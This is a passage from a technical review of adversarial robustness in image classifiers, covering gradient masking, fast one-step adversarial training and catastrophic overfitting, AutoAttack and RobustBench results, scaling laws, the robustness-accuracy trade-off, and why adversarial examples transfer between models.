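A white-box attacker can also use transferred examples, so the best white-box attack within a given budget must be at least as strong as any transfer attack. If a transfer attack causes more errors in a test, the white-box attack missed successful perturbations that the transfer attack found.

Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network made more errors on examples transferred from an undefended model (36.3%) than on examples made with its own gradients (26.6%). The undefended network showed the expected order, with 43.8% errors on transferred examples and 69.6% on examples made with its own gradients. When transferred examples cause more errors, the model may be masking its gradients, or the tester may only have chosen a weak attack or tuned it badly. Either way, the white-box result makes the model look more robust than it is.

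Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is fair only if both use the same perturbation budget and test images. Even a fair comparison can't certify a defence, because both attacks may miss the same harmful perturbations. The black-box attack may also be weak if its surrogate model masks its own gradients, since such a surrogate produces weak adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues advise testing every defence with both kinds of attack.

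Trainers can avoid the degenerate solution by using a stronger attack, such as PGD, or one that the network's weights can't influence. Ensemble Adversarial Training, by Tramèr and colleagues, does the second by adding examples computed on other, fixed models.

### How a random start rescued one-step training

Adding a random step before FGSM makes the attack stronger, but training on the resulting R+FGSM examples does not necessarily work better. When Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way, it classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly but only 18.0% of examples under a 20-step PGD attack.

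Wong and colleagues succeeded with a different random start and a larger step. They drew each coordinate of the starting perturbation uniformly from the range −ε to ε, took one step of size α along the sign of the gradient, and clipped the result to that range. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Starting point | Step size | Unaltered | PGD |
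|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Each run took about 12 minutes, roughly a sixth as long as the paper's seven-step PGD training, and the best one-step recipe's robust accuracy was less than five percentage points lower.

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves every coordinate by the full budget, so its perturbations always lie at a corner of the ball. Even with a random start, a step of 16/255 also produces only corner perturbations, because it moves every coordinate to the edge wherever it started.

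Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested and rejected this explanation in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained networks with ten-step PGD but moved each finished perturbation to a corner of the ball. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety in the perturbations was unnecessary when the attack searched well.

They argued instead that a random start helps because it makes the perturbations shorter on average. FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is better over short distances. For an input with d coordinates, the root-mean-square ℓ2 length of the perturbation is

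√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the perturbation length is about 7.1/255 times √d, compared with 8/255 times √d for plain FGSM. With α = 16/255, the formula gives the same length as plain FGSM, and Wong and colleagues' training collapsed at this setting.

If perturbation length matters, plain FGSM with a slightly smaller step should work as well as FGSM with a random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 45.4% robust accuracy with a step of 7/255 and no random start, compared with 45.6% with a random start and 36.4% with the full step. All three runs used early stopping, which ends training before robustness collapses.

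A random start leaves little safety margin. In the same study, it raised the largest workable perturbation budget from 6/255 to only 9/255, and robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a sudden collapse in which the network loses its robustness to multi-step attacks but still withstands the one-step attack used in training. The collapse often takes less than one epoch (a single pass through the training data). In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM run, it came at about epoch 23, when accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

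The network had been approaching the robust solution, but then switched to the degenerate one. Until the switch, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM. As the network switched, the gradients at an image and at random points in the perturbation ball around it stopped pointing in similar directions, which shows that the loss had become strongly non-linear.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracks a collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the one-step attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.82 to zero. However, accuracy under PGD with only three small steps rose to 86%, so a trainer who checks for collapse with too weak a multi-step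 attack will miss it.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Because the training loss is nearly flat along this path, gradient descent has almost no gradient to move the weights back toward the average.

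In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found that a collapsed network could withstand a large FGSM step but fail under a smaller one. For example, accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to answer correctly near the points that the training attack reached, but had become vulnerable between those points and the original image. They call this epsilon overfitting.

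*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features shared between classes, though this loss could just as easily be a consequence of the collapse as its cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to give a certain answer whenever a planted trigger pattern appears. The comparison fits label leaking well, with the FGSM perturbation as the trigger.

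### Which remedies hold up?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ in direction. It prevented collapse in their tests even at large perturbation budgets, but it requires a lot of extra computation. Later methods try to get the same protection with less computation.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast methods on the same networks and training schedule, with three runs each. The table gives average robust accuracy under AutoAttack and CIFAR-10 training time for some of them. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information gathered in earlier rounds, and LIET removes label information during training.

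| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 44 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |

LIET and FGSM-PGI came close to PGD training on all three datasets in well under half the time. NuAT did so only on CIFAR-10. Some methods were also unreliable from run to run. ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25.3 percentage points.

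Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but whether they surpass it depends largely on the version of PGD training used for comparison. On CIFAR-10, PGD training reached 44.3% without weight averaging, six points less than with it. The benchmark also keeps the weights that scored best against PGD on a validation set, so a run that collapses late can still get a decent score.

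Remedies that work on these datasets may fail on others. Teymourian and colleagues tested two earlier remedies on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images. N-FGSM, which uses a wider random start, and AAER, which penalises abnormal training examples, both ended with about 1.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, N-FGSM had exceeded 47% on CIFAR-10, both alone and combined with AAER.

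Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, reached 35.5% on PathMNIST with the same settings they used on every other dataset. It compares the gradient computed for the attack with the gradient at the perturbed image, which the weight update produces anyway. When the two differ, the loss is curving, and SORA takes smaller steps on the next batch. Without this adjustment, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random variation in step size lowered it only to 45.4%. These results agree better with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that the length of the step matters most, although Teymourian and colleagues stress the value of varied perturbations.

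Pan proposes repairing a collapse when it happens. After each epoch, a guard measures accuracy under PGD on a validation set and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped more than eight points below its best. The underlying one-step method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the guard and in none of four with it. The guarded runs averaged 50.5% under AutoAttack and took about half as long as PGD training.

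Four successes are too few to establish reliability, since Pan calculates that they are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. When Pan raised the threshold to ten points in one of the runs, the reset came an epoch later and the network finished at 7.9%. The guard doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because there the averaged weights lose their robustness too. In another run, the validation score stayed high while robustness on the test set disappeared.

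One-step training is therefore a reasonable way to save time on datasets where others have already tested it. On unfamiliar data, PGD training is safer, and anyone who uses a one-step method should regularly test the model against a strong multi-step attack.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

A network can mask its gradients without any adversarial training. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026), Zou, Singelée and colleagues trained image classifiers by trial and error. For each image, the network picked a label at random, half the time according to its own probabilities and half the time with equal chance for every label, to encourage exploration. It received a reward of 1 if the label was correct.

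On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way classified 88.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 90.7% for the same design with ordinary training. Under a 250-step PGD attack, the reinforcement-learning network was 55.8% accurate and the ordinary one 5.0%. The attack had an ℓ2 budget of 7.0, which is 14 times the budget RobustBench uses and enough to shift every colour value by about 32 levels out of 255. Such high accuracy against so large a perturbation, without adversarial training, is a reason to doubt the result.

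Transfer attacks confirmed the suspicion. Examples computed on the ordinary network cut the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%, and examples from a conventional network that had undergone mild adversarial training cut it to 7.9%. When the surrogate was also trained by reinforcement learning, accuracy fell only to 48.8%. Those examples were also weak against the ordinary network, which kept 48.5% accuracy. Examples from Kurakin and colleagues' network had likewise been weak against undefended models.

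Zou and colleagues traced the effect to small and unstable gradients. During an attack on the ordinary network, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-learning network, the similarity fell to about −0.2, so successive steps partly cancelled out. Its gradients were also about a sixth as long as the ordinary network's.

Stronger attacks erased nearly all the reinforcement-learning network's advantage over the ordinary one. Under one of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, the reinforcement-learning network scored 16.7% and the ordinary one 15.4%. Under Square Attack, which searches randomly without using gradients, they scored 12.0% and 11.6%. Zou and colleagues rightly conclude that reinforcement learning makes harmful perturbations harder to find but doesn't remove them.

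They recommend combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training, but the combined network also did worse on transferred examples than under a white-box attack. It kept 48.6% accuracy under white-box PGD, but only 30.9% on examples from the ordinary network and 22.6% on examples from the conventional, adversarially trained one. The PGD figure therefore overstates its robustness too. Under the AutoAttack component, it beat its conventionally trained counterpart by 36.3% to 24.9%. But that counterpart was trained only on FGSM examples with a small ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning would improve on PGD training.

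## How much robustness does adversarial training buy against an attacker with full access, and at what cost?

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The best network on the RobustBench leaderboard now has 75.3% accuracy under a stronger set of attacks, mainly because researchers trained larger networks on far more images. Robust networks remain less accurate on ordinary images than the best standard networks.

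### One test for all defences

Before 2020, most researchers chose and tuned the attacks on their own defences, so a weak defence could top the rankings if it was tested with a weak attack. Wang and Zhang's 2019 defence, for example, had a reported robust accuracy of 66.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. When Croce and Hein retested both with AutoAttack, accuracy fell to 26.9% for the newer defence and 44.0% for the older one.

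AutoAttack runs four attacks within the same budget and counts an image as correctly classified only if the network withstands all of them:

- A version of PGD maximises the cross-entropy and sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
- A second version makes the same kind of search with a different loss, aiming at nine wrong classes in turn.
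- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, the random search without gradients, makes up to 5,000 queries and keeps the changes that help.

The second version of PGD covers a weakness of the cross-entropy. Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no label, but it lowers the probability of the second class to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is in its basic form

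−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example it equals −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0), or about −0.67, both before and after the multiplication.

The table gives Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 scores for Mądry and colleagues' network and for two defences from 2020, one by Pang and colleagues and one by Xiao and colleagues.

| Network | Unaltered | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
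|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Pang and colleagues' network would have seemed nearly invulnerable if tested only with PGD on the cross-entropy loss. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB caused no errors and Square Attack caused the most. A network's accuracy against all the attacks combined can be lower than its accuracy against any one of them, because different attacks succeed on different images.

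RobustBench ranks defended models by their AutoAttack scores. Because AutoAttack is a fixed test, it can miss weaknesses specific to one defence, and designers may tune their defences to it. The maintainers therefore also accept results from adaptive attacks, which testers design for a particular defence, and they limit the kinds of model they list.

AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified robustness gives a lower bound, which is the share of test images on which the network is proven to answer correctly everywhere in the norm ball. One technique, interval bound propagation, carries the full permitted range of every pixel through the network, layer by layer. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study, the proven figure was 93.32% and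 the AutoAttack figure 93.96%, so the true value lies between them. Provably robust networks have lost much more accuracy on photographs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists a 2018 network with provable robustness that classified only 27.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

### Current scores

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with standard models. The table shows the most robust model in each category and the best standard model for the same dataset. The last column is the average loss of clean accuracy across the category, relative to a standard network of the same or a similar design.

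| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best standard model | Average loss, similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack has risen by 31 points since Mądry and colleagues' network, and clean accuracy has risen by more than six points. The gain on ImageNet is just as large. A 2019 ImageNet network in Croce and Hein's study had 27.6% robust accuracy and 63.4% clean accuracy at the same budget of 4/255.

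In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack cut the accuracy of nearly every model that lacked adversarial robustness to below 10%. Adversarial training therefore helps a great deal, but 75% accuracy under attack is still poor protection against an attacker who can choose which image to alter. If failures on different images were independent, an attacker with four images to choose from would succeed on at least one 68% of the time.

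The best standard models also differ from the robust ones in design, so the accuracy gap between them overstates how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy. Comparing similar designs is fairer but imprecise, because for about half the models Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the exact design and used the figure for a related design.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) has since reached 76.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training, using a classifier with random outputs. That score is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's because it comes from AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which averages 20 gradients at each step. The best earlier randomised defence scored 71.3% under the same test. Randomness has misled testers before. When Croce and Hein tested one randomised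 defence, its score fell from the reported 47.6% to 9.9%.

### Larger networks and more images

Mądry and colleagues' wide network classified almost all its training images correctly under attack but still misclassified most new ones. More training images were an obvious remedy. Carmon and colleagues (2019) took half a million unlabelled images from the web, labelled them with a standard classifier, and added them to adversarial training. Croce and Hein measured the resulting network's accuracy under attack at 59.5%.

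Gowal and colleagues (2020) combined extra images, a much larger network and weight averaging, and reached 65.9%. Weight averaging smooths out the fluctuations of individual updates by keeping a running average of the weights. After each update, the new average is typically 99.5% the old average and 0.5% the new weights.

Later researchers replaced web pictures with synthetic ones from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. Wang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.7% this way. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the record to 73.7% in 2024 with 300 million different synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. Amini and colleagues set the current record of 75.3% with MeanSparse, which modifies a network after adversarial training by suppressing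 small variations in its internal signals.

ImageNet studies often save computation by running the inner attack for only a few steps. *Generalist++* (2025) and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) both used three PGD steps in training.

### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more of everything would eventually solve CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the resulting test loss. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it reads

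L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The third, E, is the loss that would remain even if both were unlimited in size. Poorer synthetic images raise E as well as B, so adding more of them can't fully make up for their lower quality.

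The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the computation calls for a network and a dataset each roughly three times as large. By this standard, the earlier record holder had too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network less than a third as large and gained almost one point of robust accuracy, which is good evidence that the formula works near the range of the experiments.

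The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% as compute increases. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The study's record network used a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

The details of an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude deserve little trust. The laws also describe only one family of networks, one dataset and one training recipe, and a better recipe would change the constants. MeanSparse has already added 1.6 points without further scaling. A safer conclusion is that reaching 90% with 2024 methods by scaling alone would have taken an impractical amount of computation.

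### When the attack changes what people see

A ceiling below 100% could come from the formula itself or from attacked images that really have no correct answer. To find out which, three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network. The people's accuracy averaged about 64%, which was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions.

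The team classed an image as valid if two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the four chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had added something that looked like that class. One image of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to people.

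If people would label all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. This agreement is only suggestive, because three colleagues are a tiny sample and they were shown the images most likely to confuse them. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, so those images account for only part of its failures.

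Robust networks are probably more prone to this problem than standard ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that the input gradients of robust networks highlight features that people also notice. An attack that follows these gradients changes visible parts of the object, while an attack on a standard network usually adds what looks like noise.

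For about 7% of the test images, the attack found a point within the ball of radius 8/255 where people no longer agreed with the original label. This undermines the assumption that the true label stays the same everywhere in the ball. To score 100%, a network would have to give the original label at those points, even though people disagree with it.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues devised a simple classification problem in which robustness necessarily reduces accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d further features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

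With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. Standard training can therefore achieve higher accuracy by relying on this average and largely ignoring the reliable feature, which is right only 95% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The average of the weak features then has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same budget only moves the reliable feature from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

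A classifier that uses both kinds of feature faces the same trade-off. Suppose its clean accuracy is 99%. The reliable feature is wrong in 5% of cases, but the classifier can be wrong in only 1%, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the cases where the two disagree. In the 95% of cases where the reliable feature is right, the attacker changes the weak features to create the same disagreement. The classifier is then right in at most a fifth of those cases, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

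More data doesn't help here, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar effect in experiments on MNIST. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, presumably by discouraging the network from relying on accidental patterns. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

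### Setting the balance with TRADES

Zhang and colleagues split robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of images the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right without an attack, but which are close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to push them across. A network with 90% clean and 50% robust accuracy has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 40%.

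Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output. The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the original and perturbed images, whether or not the predicted label is right. The second term doesn't involve the true label y, so trainers can also apply it to unlabelled images. The inner attack has to start slightly away from x, because at x the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

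A larger 1/λ puts more weight on robustness. Zhang and colleagues varied 1/λ on CIFAR-10, using a small residual network and a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of about 8/255.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The gain in robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost shrinks steadily. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1.0.

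Another way to reduce the trade-off is to combine a robust classifier with a standard one. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method of this kind, has the highest clean accuracy of the ℓ∞ models in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison, at 95.2%. Some methods slightly improve both clean and robust accuracy. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, *Generalist++* raised an ImageNet network's clean accuracy from 64.0% to 65.5% and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points.

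### Robust overfitting

Running standard training for longer rarely hurts accuracy on new images, but running adversarial training for longer can reduce accuracy on new attacked images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* when they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 epochs. Accuracy on attacked test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

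They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. On ImageNet at 4/255, further training cut the robust accuracy of a published model from 37.3% to 14.5%. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it also affects training with multi-step PGD, and it reduces robustness over many epochs instead of destroying it at once.

The simplest remedy for this overfitting is early stopping, guided by robust accuracy on images held out from training. A thousand held-out images were enough to come within 0.2 points of the best result on the test set. Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor standard remedies such as penalising large weights or masking parts of the training images removed the problem. Larger networks also overfitted, although their best and final scores were both higher.

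Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. The original TRADES result of 56.6% came from an early checkpoint, and Rice and colleagues' own TRADES run fell to 49.4% by the end of training. Ordinary PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same network design under the same attack. In later tests with AutoAttack, an early-stopped PGD network scored 53.4% and the TRADES network 53.1%. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had therefore come from early stopping rather than new loss functions. Only extra unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping, and the two together raised a smaller network's score from 53.3% to 59.8%.

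### Is the loss of clean accuracy necessary?

Robust overfitting suggests that robust networks lose accuracy because they generalise badly, not because accuracy and robustness conflict. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued this in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring the distance between classes. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes differ by 0.21 in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, while the usual perturbation budget is 0.031.

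After an attack, an image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.18 from any other, so a classifier that always picks the class with the nearest image would be perfectly robust on these images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is "not intrinsic" to image classification. The problem Tsipras and colleagues devised has no such gap between classes, because its normal distributions overlap.

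Results from real networks fit this view. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly, but only 83.5% of test images. Under attack, the figures were 93.5% and 43.5%. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. With dropout, one TRADES network gained 8 points of robust accuracy and about 2 points of clean accuracy on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The two could not have risen together if the trade-off between them had been what limited accuracy.

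Their proof establishes only that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Building it would require knowing every image that belongs to each class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, but a robust one may be infeasible to learn. An ordinary classifier can read the label from a single coordinate, while a robust one has to learn an arbitrary rule over the remaining coordinates, and a limited training sample may contain little information about that rule.

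Neither side's argument accounts for the invalid images. Even if real CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far apart, a small perturbation can turn one into a picture that people would label differently. The nearest-image classifier would keep the original label and count as robust, although people would call its answer wrong.

Progress on CIFAR-10 supports Yang and colleagues' explanation for most of the loss of accuracy seen so far. More images and larger networks raised clean and robust accuracy together, which would be surprising if Mądry and colleagues' network had already been near a fundamental limit. There is still a trade-off at any given scale, since the TRADES results show that changing the weighting raises one kind of accuracy and lowers the other.

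## Why do attacks made on one model fool another?

A transfer attack follows the surrogate's gradient instead of the target's. For small perturbations, its success depends mainly on how closely the two gradients agree. It is harder to explain why separately trained models have similar gradients, and researchers have proposed several answers.

### How far the gradients agree

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, started from the linear approximation behind FGSM. Write g for the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ for the surrogate's. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε adds ε · sgn(ĝ) to the input, which changes the target's loss by approximately

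ε · Σᵢ sgn(ĝᵢ) · gᵢ

Under a linear approximation, changing coordinate i by ε raises the target model's loss by ε|gᵢ| if the change has the same sign as the gradient gᵢ, and lowers it by the same amount if the signs differ. A white-box attacker matches every sign and raises the loss by ε · Σ|gᵢ|, the largest increase the approximation allows.

Suppose the target's gradient is (3, −2, 1, −1) and the surrogate's signs are (+, −, −, +). The four coordinates contribute 3ε, 2ε, −ε and −ε, so the loss rises by 3ε, compared with 7ε for a white-box attack. The loss rises even though the surrogate has only two of the four signs right, because those two belong to the largest entries. If only the signs of the two small entries were right, the attack would lower the loss by 3ε.

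Because an image has thousands of coordinates, a surrogate's gradient can be useful for an attack even if it agrees only slightly with the target's. If all the target's gradient entries are the same size and the surrogate gets 55% of their signs right, the attack raises the target's loss by a tenth as much as a white-box attack would, far more than random noise usually does. For ℓ2 attacks, this fraction equals the cosine similarity between the two gradients.

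Demontis and colleagues tested this account on classifiers that separate handwritten 8s from 9s, training surrogates and targets on different images. The more closely a surrogate's gradients matched the target's, the closer the transferred attack's error rate came to that of a white-box attack. The size of the target's gradient also mattered, as the formula predicts. Models of the same kind trained with a stronger penalty on complexity had smaller gradients, and white-box attacks did less damage to them.

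Simpler surrogates also produced better transfer attacks on average, even with only a fifth of the training data. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to their smoother loss. A complex model's loss has local peaks that depend on its particular training sample, and an attack may climb a peak that the target's loss doesn't have. They measured how much each surrogate's loss varied across training samples and found that attacks transferred better from surrogates whose loss varied less.

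These were small classifiers on an easy task, and the evidence on smoothness from other settings is less consistent. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes conflicting results on whether adversarial examples transfer better when they lie in flatter regions of the loss.

The linear explanation also can't account for every case of transfer. Demontis and colleagues fooled random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no usable gradient. One tree classified an image as an "8" whenever a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and an attack computed on another model happened to raise that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

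### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Two models are more likely to share a direction that fools them both if many directions fool each one. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions fool a model. Under a linear approximation of the loss, 1/α² perpendicular directions (rounded down) can each achieve at least a fraction α of the largest possible rise in loss, as long as the input has that many coordinates. If a fifth of the largest rise is enough to change the label, 25 perpendicular directions fool the model.

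On two fully connected MNIST networks with an ℓ2 budget of 5, an average of about 44 perpendicular directions fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of those also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the target 89% of the time. With convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the surrogate and only two transferred.

The same study measured how far an input must move to cross each model's decision boundary. The boundaries of two models were usually closer to each other than to the input. A perturbation that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may therefore fail on the target, but one that goes somewhat further usually succeeds. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' early finding that larger distortions transferred far better.

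Adversarial training moved the boundary surprisingly little in this experiment. The average gap between the surrogate's and target's boundaries in the attack direction grew from 0.32 to 0.63. Since the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the input, a perturbation of about 2.3, less than half the budget, was enough on average to cross both. But the budget was large, and the adversarial training followed early methods rather than PGD.

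When two models' decision boundaries lie close together, one perturbation can cross both, but this doesn't explain why training puts the boundaries close together. Attacks also don't always transfer between vulnerable models. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which linear and quadratic models were both vulnerable, but attacks did not transfer between them.

### Features that people do not use

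Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the common cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

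E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. One example is the average of the many weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' classification problem.

Standard training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people would notice it. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network should also fool the other.

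To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that look mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes a standard network label the image "cat". It still looks like a dog to a person.
3. Store the image with the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
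4. Train a new network on these images in the standard way.
5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original images. It could not have learned anything useful about real cats if the adversarial perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network.

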